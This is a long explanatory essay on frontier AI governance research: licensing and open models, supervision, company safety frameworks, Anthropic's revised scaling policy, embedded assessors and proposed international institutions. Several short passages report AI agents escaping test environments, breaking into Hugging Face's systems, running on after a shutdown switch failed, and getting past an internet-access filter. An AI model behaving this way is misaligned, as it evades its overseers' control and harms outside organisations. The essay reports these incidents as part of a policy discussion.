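Licensing would have the greatest effect on developers who publish their models' parameters, because nobody can take a published model back. GovAI addressed this in autumn 2023, when Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They agreed that open-source software had done enormous good and that openly releasing most AI had so far been beneficial. But they expected that some models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

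Open software tends to become safer because many people look for flaws and the owner can fix them. Seger and colleagues argued that this would work less well for AI, because flaws in a model take a lot of time and money to find and are hard to repair. A developer also cannot make anyone install the repaired version, and criminals have good reason to keep the old one. Anyone with the parameters can remove the safeguards or train the model to do new harmful things.

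Seger and colleagues therefore suggested ways to get some of the benefits of openness with less risk. A company could release a model in stages, give researchers and auditors special access, or let the public take part in decisions about it. Where the stakes were high and companies would not act, they wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, fines or licences.

Kapoor, Narayanan and others responded a few months later in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued for judging open models by their marginal risk, which is how much more harm they make possible than closed models or older tools such as web search. If anyone can already find harmful instructions online, publishing a model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. They found weak evidence of marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, and low marginal risk from automated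 searches for software flaws, which defenders also use.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework. A researcher describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place, then gives evidence for the risk that open models add, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues thought earlier studies had disagreed so sharply partly because each had completed different steps.

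The two sides disagreed less than the argument suggests. Anderljung and colleagues had written that an ability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk compared with having no access. Seger and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices supports the sceptics about the models of that time. The participants used AI without safety filters, which makes the trial relevant to open models.

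The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do while the evidence is unclear. A government that waits for proof of added risk will sometimes get it only after release, when nobody can recall the model. Restricting any model that might be dangerous will sometimes block a harmless one and leave the technology with a few companies. The better choice depends on how severe the worst misuse could be and how well people can defend against it, which may differ between fraud and biological weapons, for example.

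### From licences to supervision

GovAI does not publish an official position on licensing, and its blog posts represent their authors' views. But its researchers' proposals have changed since 2023. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues asked how specific the law should be. A principle might require frontier AI to be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test models with a particular protocol. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but a company can satisfy an outdated test without making its model safer. Principles last longer but leave companies unsure what they have to do.

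The team recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and quickly hiring more expert regulators. They expected regulators to add rules as people learned more. They listed seven assumptions behind this advice, including that safety methods are new, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that developers' interests differ from the public's. They said anyone who rejects these assumptions might prefer more rules.

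Their approach depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since recognizing a careless test is easier than designing a good one. However, a regulator with little expertise may accept a careless test if the company presents it well.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills suggested supervising AI developers the way banks are supervised. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees, review new products before launch and tell a bank to change what worries them. Wills thought AI supervisors could start by spreading good safety practices between companies and use stronger powers if they found serious risks. A supervisor could also learn what a company's newest models can do before the public hears of them.

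Wills's proposal still includes a kind of licence. Parliament or Congress would forbid companies to train models above some amount of compute unless they accepted supervision, and supervisors could revoke a licence in extreme cases. Unlike the licensing that Howard feared, the proposal would let a company train a model without first proving it safe. Wills expects supervisors to face the same risk of capture, because AI companies pay far more than governments. In his full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he accepts that supervisors often have real power and limited accountability, but argues that they often use that power well.

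*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, builds on Wills's work and argues that supervisors should be assigned to particular companies and oversee them continuously. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators who would also have permanent access, but only with the companies' consent.

Supervision of a few large companies does not reach the many developers who modify their models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), another GovAI paper, proposes voluntary guidance for these developers first, then rules for the companies that made the original models, and direct rules for the modifiers only if necessary. This spares small companies, which partly answers the criticism that regulation favours large ones. But it is least effective for open-weight models, because their makers have little control over what others do with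 them.

GovAI researchers have also studied what to do when dangerous abilities spread anyway, a subject the 2023 paper had left to others. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes a repeated cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses and measuring whether they work. It calls a society that can do this well "resilient". For example, officials might learn that models help people order dangerous DNA, require suppliers to screen orders, and then place test orders to see whether the screening works. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that licences only delay the problem is weaker if governments use the delay this way.

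*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) applied these ideas to Britain. British governments had long preferred Howard's approach, and in a 2022 policy paper the government told existing regulators to "regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Ritchie and colleagues thought this was no longer enough and recommended a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. They also wanted defences against AI tools that design biological material, and new laws on copyright, discrimination and AI agents.

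### What legislators have enacted

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the 2023 paper's building blocks. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission when a model passes the compute threshold. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or make it withdraw a model. The Act does not require developers to get a licence to train or release a model.

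California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) leaves more to the companies. Developers that train models above the state's compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year must publish their own safety framework and follow it. They must report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise serious safety concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state requires a licence. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

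California's revenue limit exempts small companies from the main duties, so the law does little to protect large companies from competition. It also resembles a proposal by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They wanted to regulate large developers as businesses, rather than regulate particular models or uses, mainly so that the public and policymakers could learn how serious the risks are.

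Britain still has no frontier AI law, although the government elected in 2024 promised one. Fladgate reports that in September 2026 a parliamentary committee on human rights called for an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute. The same month, Anthropic declined to let the institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first such refusal for a major model. Anthropic could refuse because the testing is voluntary.

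Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI either. President Trump called safety warnings a "hoax" at the United Nations in September 2026. Days later he signed a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The charge that regulation favours incumbents also persists in Washington. When Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned that this could look like "moat digging".

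Wiblin expects broad support in the Congress elected in November 2026 for narrower measures, such as protecting models against theft by China, and perhaps for incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Most of these would fit the 2023 paper's ideas on reporting and security. Licensing would also face legal questions. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that free speech law may give models some protection but would not rule out regulation. The government would have to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model.

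### What would show that licensing is needed

Legislators in Europe, California and New York accepted the argument for learning more about frontier AI but did not require developers to get a licence. This fits the 2023 paper's caution, but it does not prove that licensing would be a mistake. Politicians may have avoided it because they lacked expert staff, thought the danger too uncertain, or faced opposition from companies.

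Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants independent checks of whether developers meet federal standards. If those checks fail to prevent a serious threat, its blueprint would let the government ask a court to block or halt a system's development or use. When the evidence is unclear, the government would have to persuade a judge, whereas under licensing the company would have to persuade a regulator. Going to court after the checks fail is enough if officials notice the threat while they can still stop it.

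The events of September 2026 support both sides. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, without a regulator's order, because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. But agents at several companies had already broken out of tests, and when an automatic switch failed to stop one OpenAI model, the model ran for more than two hours until engineers intervened. Requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented these incidents, because they happened before release. Rules on training and testing might have, and so might a supervisor inside the company.

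California's incident reports will provide better evidence if the state examines them closely. If companies repeatedly break their own frameworks or release models despite bad test results, disclosure is not enough. Governments could also compare what official testers, such as Britain's institute, and companies find in the same models. A regulator would have a strong claim to decide on releases if it regularly caught serious problems that companies had missed. Otherwise, its reviews would delay releases without making them much safer.

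Licensing also works only while few organisations can build dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that if millions of people could build them, governments might do better to regulate how people use the models and to defend against dangerous uses, much as Howard had proposed.

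## Advice to frontier developers on their own safety practices

Frontier developers still choose most of their own safety measures, because few laws prescribe them in detail. GovAI's researchers first asked experts which measures companies should adopt and designed some of the tools themselves. Since 2025 they have also studied whether companies' promises are binding.

### What experts wanted from developers

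*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an expert survey, conducted in April and May 2023, on 50 practices that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic might adopt. Of the 92 people invited, mostly from universities, nonprofits and the companies themselves, 51 replied. They rated each practice from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

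On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with a practice and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. Seven practices each had the agreement of 98 per cent, all but one of the respondents. These included assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, restricting how people may use a model, and letting outsiders audit it. The lowest-rated practices were telling other developers before releasing a powerful model (0.4), avoiding sudden jumps in capability between releases (0.6) and letting developers examine one another (0.7). Telling the government before a release scored 0.9.

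Company employees were less supportive than academics of telling the government (0.5 against 1.5), and less supportive than everyone else of pausing development when tests reveal a dangerous capability (1.4 against 1.9). The sample was small and neither difference was statistically significant, but both practices could leave a company with less control over its own plans.

Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at the companies in question. Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, and they acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew and had left out safety engineers from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Company employees also agreed more overall than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but the test treated each person's ratings, up to 50 of them, as separate observations. The survey is good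 evidence that people inside a fairly small field shared a list of practices, but weaker evidence that the list was right. The statements were also general enough that two people who supported outside audits might have meant different things, such as a week of testing and a permanent inspector.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider group and focused on how to set the thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, helped the researchers reach participants. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked for private companies.

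Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and, less strongly, letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They were most divided over whether to define any thresholds by training compute.

Private-sector respondents were again less enthusiastic about outside involvement. On average, they rated the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold at 0.5, compared with 1.33 among everyone else. The published private-sector averages are all multiples of a twelfth, so they probably come from only about a dozen people. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have made them look more widely accepted than they are.

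### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Developers set out thresholds in their safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the four usual parts of a framework. The company works out how its models could lead to catastrophe, tests them for the relevant abilities, decides which safeguards each level of ability requires, and arranges for someone to check that staff follow the policy. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a nerve agent needs filters on its answers and better protection against theft. If tests found that ability before the safeguards were ready, the company would hold the model back.

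Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic followed. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, another 13 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But by October 2025 only 13 organisations had published one, including the original four, so at least four signatories were months late.

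The frameworks also differ in substance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields rather than catastrophes alone, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Most companies define their limits by what a model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler and colleagues considered limiting the probability and severity of harm instead, as aviation and nuclear regulators do. A company could estimate a model's risk and compare it directly with the limit, or use the limit to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards.

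Righetti built his model of bioterrorism for a different purpose, but it shows how a company could do the latter calculation. By his figures, each additional 1 per cent of science graduates able to make a virus adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A company willing to add at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance would have to act once its AI model raised the graduates' success rate by about three points. The laboratory trial of 2025 was far too small to detect a gain of that size.

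Risk estimates are uncertain, which is a good reason to base daily decisions on capabilities. But a company that does so has still decided how much risk it will accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capability thresholds can include this decision without stating it. If the company also published a risk limit, outsiders could dispute it.

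### Grading the frameworks

Alaga and colleagues wanted governments, researchers and the public to be able to compare frameworks. Their rubric has seven criteria, each with three indicators:

- **Credibility:** would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
- **Robustness:** does it allow for uncertainty?
- **Feasibility:** how hard are the commitments to meet?
- **Compliance:** how likely is the company to meet them?
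- **Empowerment:** do the people who carry it out have enough authority?
- **Transparency:** can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- **External scrutiny:** do third parties examine it?

Graders mark a framework from A to F on each criterion. They can do this through a survey, a workshop after which they may revise their marks, or an audit with access to confidential information. The criteria can conflict. A promise to stop all work at the slightest doubt would score well on credibility but badly on feasibility. Alaga and colleagues did not weight the criteria, so two graders could agree on every mark and still disagree about which framework was better.

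### Auditors who report to the board

A good framework has little effect if staff ignore it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that companies employ auditors who report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they check. Many companies organise their controls in three lines: teams manage the risks of their own work, specialists in risk and compliance oversee those teams, and internal auditors check both.

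If a framework requires staff to test every model before colleagues use it, an auditor could pick several models, compare the test dates with the dates of first use, and tell the board about any tests that staff had skipped. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any leading developer had an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board committee on risk.

Schuett acknowledged that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain control of the auditors, and that auditors can only report weaknesses they recognise. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines, among other questions, whether to use employees or outside firms. Employees make it easier to protect secrets, while outside firms are more independent. Either way, the board has to be willing to act on a bad report.

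### Arguing that a model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A safety case has to explain why a test score means that a model is safe, which readers would have to work out for themselves from test results alone.

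Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote one for cyberattacks. The team came from GovAI and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They chose what they considered the simplest argument, that a model is unable to cause serious harm even without safeguards. The developer would build it in five steps:

1. Claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divide attacks into known and new types.
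2. List the ways a known type of attack could cause harm and start with the easiest, such as an amateur finding flaws in the computers that run a power station. A model that cannot help with this probably cannot help with anything harder.
3. Choose test tasks that resemble the attack, such as exercises in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a practice system.
4. Measure how people do without the model and set the limit accordingly. An amateur using it must not perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.
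5. Run the tests, try hard to bring out everything the model can do, and have outsiders review the results.

Nobody can write tests for new types of attack in advance, so the developer has to show that it will watch for them and can quickly withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. For example, evaluators might choose tasks the model does badly, hostile governments might improve the model with secret data, and a company might be reluctant to withdraw a profitable product.

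The template treats each claim as either true or false. If a case depended on five independent claims, each 90 per cent likely to be true, there would be only a 59 per cent chance that all five were true. Goemans and colleagues suggested attaching probabilities to claims in future work. They also saw no sure way to show that a developer had thought of every danger.

Developers of some leading models can no longer use the inability argument. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm, and both are harder to show than that a model failed a capability test.

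### Whether the promises bind

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a GovAI paper, proposes that an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised such reviews, and Illinois has since required large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit. A compliance review does not assess whether the framework is good enough, so a company with an undemanding framework could still pass.

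It is also hard for a reviewer to show that a company has broken a vague promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines a more specific weakness. At least six of the 13 frameworks refer to competitors' models as a baseline for judging risk, and some let a company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

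Anthropic's 2023 framework allowed the company to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 the company extended this to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a similar clause in February 2025 and removed the clause's broadest wording that September. OpenAI added one in April 2025, promising to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

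The companies are applying the marginal-risk argument for open models to their rivals' models. Williams and colleagues replied that a company would first have to know what a rival's model can do and how the rival protects it. Rivals keep some of this secret, and Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold.

The reasoning also fails for some kinds of harm. If chatbots damage some users' mental health, the harm will grow as more people use poorly protected models. An attacker may also do more with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. Small increases in risk can add up too. If six companies in turn each accepted 5 per cent more risk than the one before, the level would rise by about a third. Williams and colleagues doubted that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures on the grounds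 that a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, compared the new version with the earlier ones.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would stop development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place | No such commitment |
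| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic would adopt them, but could lower them if rivals lacked equivalent ones | Anthropic recommends them to the industry and will adopt them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Part of Anthropic's own future requirements | A recommendation to the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models used only inside the company |
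| Future plans | Broad standards for later levels of capability | A public list of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

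Williams and Freund reacted badly at first, then came to a more favourable view. They thought Anthropic had to keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last option, and valued the new reports because no other company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they complained that Anthropic still largely judges itself and could have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They also thought it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that companies can't act alone.

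Their defence rests on the view that Anthropic probably would not have paused anyway. If so, dropping the promise reduced safety only slightly, but the promise had never offered much protection either. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, conceded in an EA Forum post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back potentially unsafe models if somebody else released one first.

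Anthropic kept its standing with outside graders after the change. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade of any company. By then, the policy had reached version 3.4.

### Assessors inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model remotely before its release, so they cannot see how the developer's own staff and AI agents use it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose letting independent evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. Banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already accept on-site inspectors.

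METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The evaluators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

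Charnock and colleagues want assessors to stay at a company permanently. The assessors would examine how the company monitors its agents, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether its models behave as intended, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive details, but could not delete findings just because they were unfavourable. A senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

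The main objections to hosting assessors are that they might learn trade secrets, expose the company to lawsuits and take up employees' time. Supervision, vetting and waiting periods before an assessor can join a rival would reduce the risk to secrets. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host assessors but left most of these terms open.

### Learning quickly and giving way

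The argument for voluntary practice is that companies can try something within weeks, while a law takes years and may fix the wrong method in place. Schuett and colleagues described the hoped-for sequence in 2023: companies experiment, good practices spread, standards bodies write them down and legislators adopt them. Safety frameworks have broadly followed this sequence. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and legislators in the EU, California and New York later drew on the idea. Embedded assessment went from a pilot to promises by two chief executives in six months.

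The counterargument is that companies abandon whatever puts them at a disadvantage. Anthropic's rewriting supports this most clearly, because the company gave competition as the reason. In September it also refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test a model before release, which shows how easily a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement.

Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 count against the strongest version of that argument. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No law required either company to stop, and both were giving up time in a close race.

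But these pauses came after models had broken into other organisations' systems, so they are better evidence that companies respond to accidents than that they prevent them. OpenAI's pause did not solve the problem either. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, and OpenAI paused again, according to the Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI showed restraint more clearly when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because it acted on its own tests before the public had the model.

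Voluntary practice has therefore done best at producing new methods and reports, which take away little of a company's lead. It has done worse at holding companies to demanding promises about future models, where a pause might last months and rivals might not join in. Embedded assessors could fit either pattern. Hosting them is a small burden compared with a pause, but a damaging report could do a company serious harm, and Charnock and colleagues want governments eventually to hear about serious concerns that companies leave unresolved. Under the present promises, a company that disliked what its assessors found could still end the arrangement.

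## Proposals for international institutions

A national law can require a company to keep its safety promises, but it cannot bind a competitor abroad. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for weakening its own safety policy. In the summer of 2023, GovAI researchers co-wrote two papers on how governments could cooperate. One compares four kinds of international institution, and the other sets out a single scheme in detail.

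### Four models and their precedents

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted the tasks that governments might need to share into four possible institutions. It described two weaknesses in purely national rules. People can use or misuse a model far from the country that regulates its developer, and governments may regulate their own companies leniently for fear of losing to rivals. Three of the paper's 11 authors, including Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. Robert Trager was at GovAI and Oxford, and the others came from universities, though one of them also did contract work for OpenAI.

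A *Commission on Frontier AI* would gather experts to assess what advanced AI can do, how it could help or harm people, and how to manage it. The precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Its most recent assessment at the time had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was much thinner, and experts disagreed about whether the worst risks were real. Ho and colleagues also worried about political influence. Governments nominate the IPCC's experts, but climate science is mature enough to limit how far they can influence its conclusions, and AI research is not yet. They thought a smaller, less formal panel might keep up better with fast-changing technology.

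An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they do. Ho and colleagues describe a range of checks, starting with self-reporting by states, as under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how states regulate their airlines. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and an AI equivalent might inspect large data centres. The more intrusive the check, the harder it is to get states to agree. States fear that rivals will cheat and that inspectors will steal secrets. Standards also take a long time to negotiate, while a model at the frontier one year may be outdated and widely available the next.

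A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would widen access to AI, as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, does for immunisation. Gavi funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poorer countries. The Collaborative could bargain for cheaper access to models, or pay for one that works well in languages that companies neglect. It could also offer membership as a reward to countries that accept safety rules. Ho and colleagues doubted that access alone would help people without the training, infrastructure and local businesses to use it. They also saw a risk of misuse that vaccines do not pose, because a model able to repair security flaws in power stations could help someone exploit them.

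An *AI Safety Project* would bring researchers, engineers and computing power together to work on making AI reliable. Its precedent is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries fund jointly. Safety researchers may do their best work inside the companies that build the models, and moving them to the Project could leave those companies less careful. Unlike CERN, which runs its own accelerators, the Project would depend on private companies for the systems it studied, and they may refuse access for fear that someone will copy a model.

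Ho and colleagues did not claim that these four groupings were the best, and they left open whether new or existing bodies should do the work.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed something close to the second model. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify the states that met them. Certified states would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them AI chips. Two of the paper's 12 authors, Trager and Lennart Heim, were at GovAI, and two worked at Microsoft.

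The scheme does not cover AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for arms control, because arms control is slow and private companies were doing most of the frontier work.

The standards could require each state to license large training projects, the companies that run them, and the data centres they use. As examples, Trager and colleagues suggest covering models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips. DeepSeek's V3 would have passed both marks, with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP on 2,048 chips. If China had joined the scheme before DeepSeek trained V3, it would have worked roughly like this:

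1. A Chinese regulator licenses DeepSeek and its data centre, reviews the plan for V3 in advance and decides what safeguards the model needs.
2. The IAIO examines the regulator. It checks that Chinese law contains the agreed standards and that officials enforce them, but it does not inspect DeepSeek.
3. Suppose the IAIO finds that Chinese data centres often rent chips to unlicensed companies and that nobody punishes them. China loses its certificate.
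4. Certified states stop importing products that rely on AI trained in China, and may stop selling it AI chips.
5. Chinese exporters lose sales, including those that followed the rules, and press their government to enforce the law.

Civil aviation already works much like this. ICAO audits each state's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results, but does not penalize states. The US Federal Aviation Administration can then bar a country's airlines from the United States if its oversight falls short. China and the European Union have related rules. ICAO also helps states that fail. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. The IAIO would offer similar help, and could monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it.

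Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the improvement. The figures show that international standards are compatible with a very good safety record, but not that they caused it.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on border controls. Officials can refuse entry to an airliner, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and customs officers could not tell if an engineer in Germany had used one to design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that trade controls would have to develop further. An import ban would probably work best against large companies that openly sell AI services, and worst against open-weight models.

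Most agreements depend on states choosing to punish those who break them, and each state would prefer to leave the trouble and expense to others. Trager and colleagues suggested requiring every certified state to write the trade bans into its own law, so that punishment would follow automatically unless governments acted to prevent it. The drawback is that fewer states might join at first, and if a large market later left, others might follow.

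The scheme also presumes that the leading AI states regulate their own developers first. Congress still has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the United States would not meet this condition today. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack for GovAI, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and let trade draw in the rest. But if the European Union started without the United States, its members would have to refuse many of the world's best models.

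### Which subjects need international rules

The 2023 papers focused less on which parts of AI policy could stay national. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) examined nine areas of policy on data, compute and models. They warned that cooperation is complex and costly, and asked of each area whether harms cross borders, whether companies can escape a rule by moving, whether some governments lack the means to regulate, and whether companies and regulators would gain from compatible rules.

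The researchers found strong benefits from international action in several areas, including oversight of companies that provide computing power. If only Britain made cloud companies check their customers, a developer could rent chips elsewhere, and the resulting model could still do harm in Britain. Many governments could not run the checks themselves, and cloud companies that operate in dozens of countries would rather follow one set of rules. A rule about how a city's housing office uses an algorithm would benefit much less from international action, because the office cannot move abroad and most of the people it might harm live nearby.

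*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reports that work on international AI standards had mainly concerned market efficiency and ethics, citing a 2019 GovAI paper. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization had therefore done little about frontier safety despite years of activity.

### Sharing the benefits

GovAI later returned to the Collaborative's goal of widening access to AI. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis found that supporters of sharing have different goals. Some want faster economic growth in poorer countries, while others want those countries to be able to build AI themselves and influence its direction. Strategists in leading AI states may see sharing as a way to win allies, reward countries that adopt safety standards or make losing an AI race seem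 less damaging.

A frontier state or company could share the resources for building AI, such as chips and training for engineers. It could share access to finished systems, perhaps by charging less in poorer countries. Or it could share money, for instance through the windfall clause that GovAI researchers had proposed in 2020. A government that wants its own AI industry would gain little from cheap subscriptions to an American chatbot, although they might help its schools and clinics sooner. Money gives recipients the most freedom, but it is also what companies have the least reason to share.

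Clare and colleagues also considered whether sharing was necessary. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models was falling quickly. Still, Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2026 that over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Lower prices had not closed the gap, which supports Ho and colleagues' view that access is only part of the problem.

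Sharing also creates dependence. A country that runs its hospitals on donated foreign models gives the donor a way to put pressure on it, which may be why the donor offers them. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects which countries benefit from AI. A programme that both powers trusted would therefore be unusual, but a safety regime that used access to AI as its reward might need one.

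### What the AI summits are for

Governments began a series of AI summits in 2023 that could have been a step toward such institutions. Before the first, Garfinkel and Heim called it a possibly fleeting opportunity to bring China into global AI governance in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* China attended that summit, at Bletchley Park, and signed its declaration. By early 2025 the summits had also produced the International AI Safety Report and the safety commitments companies made in Seoul.

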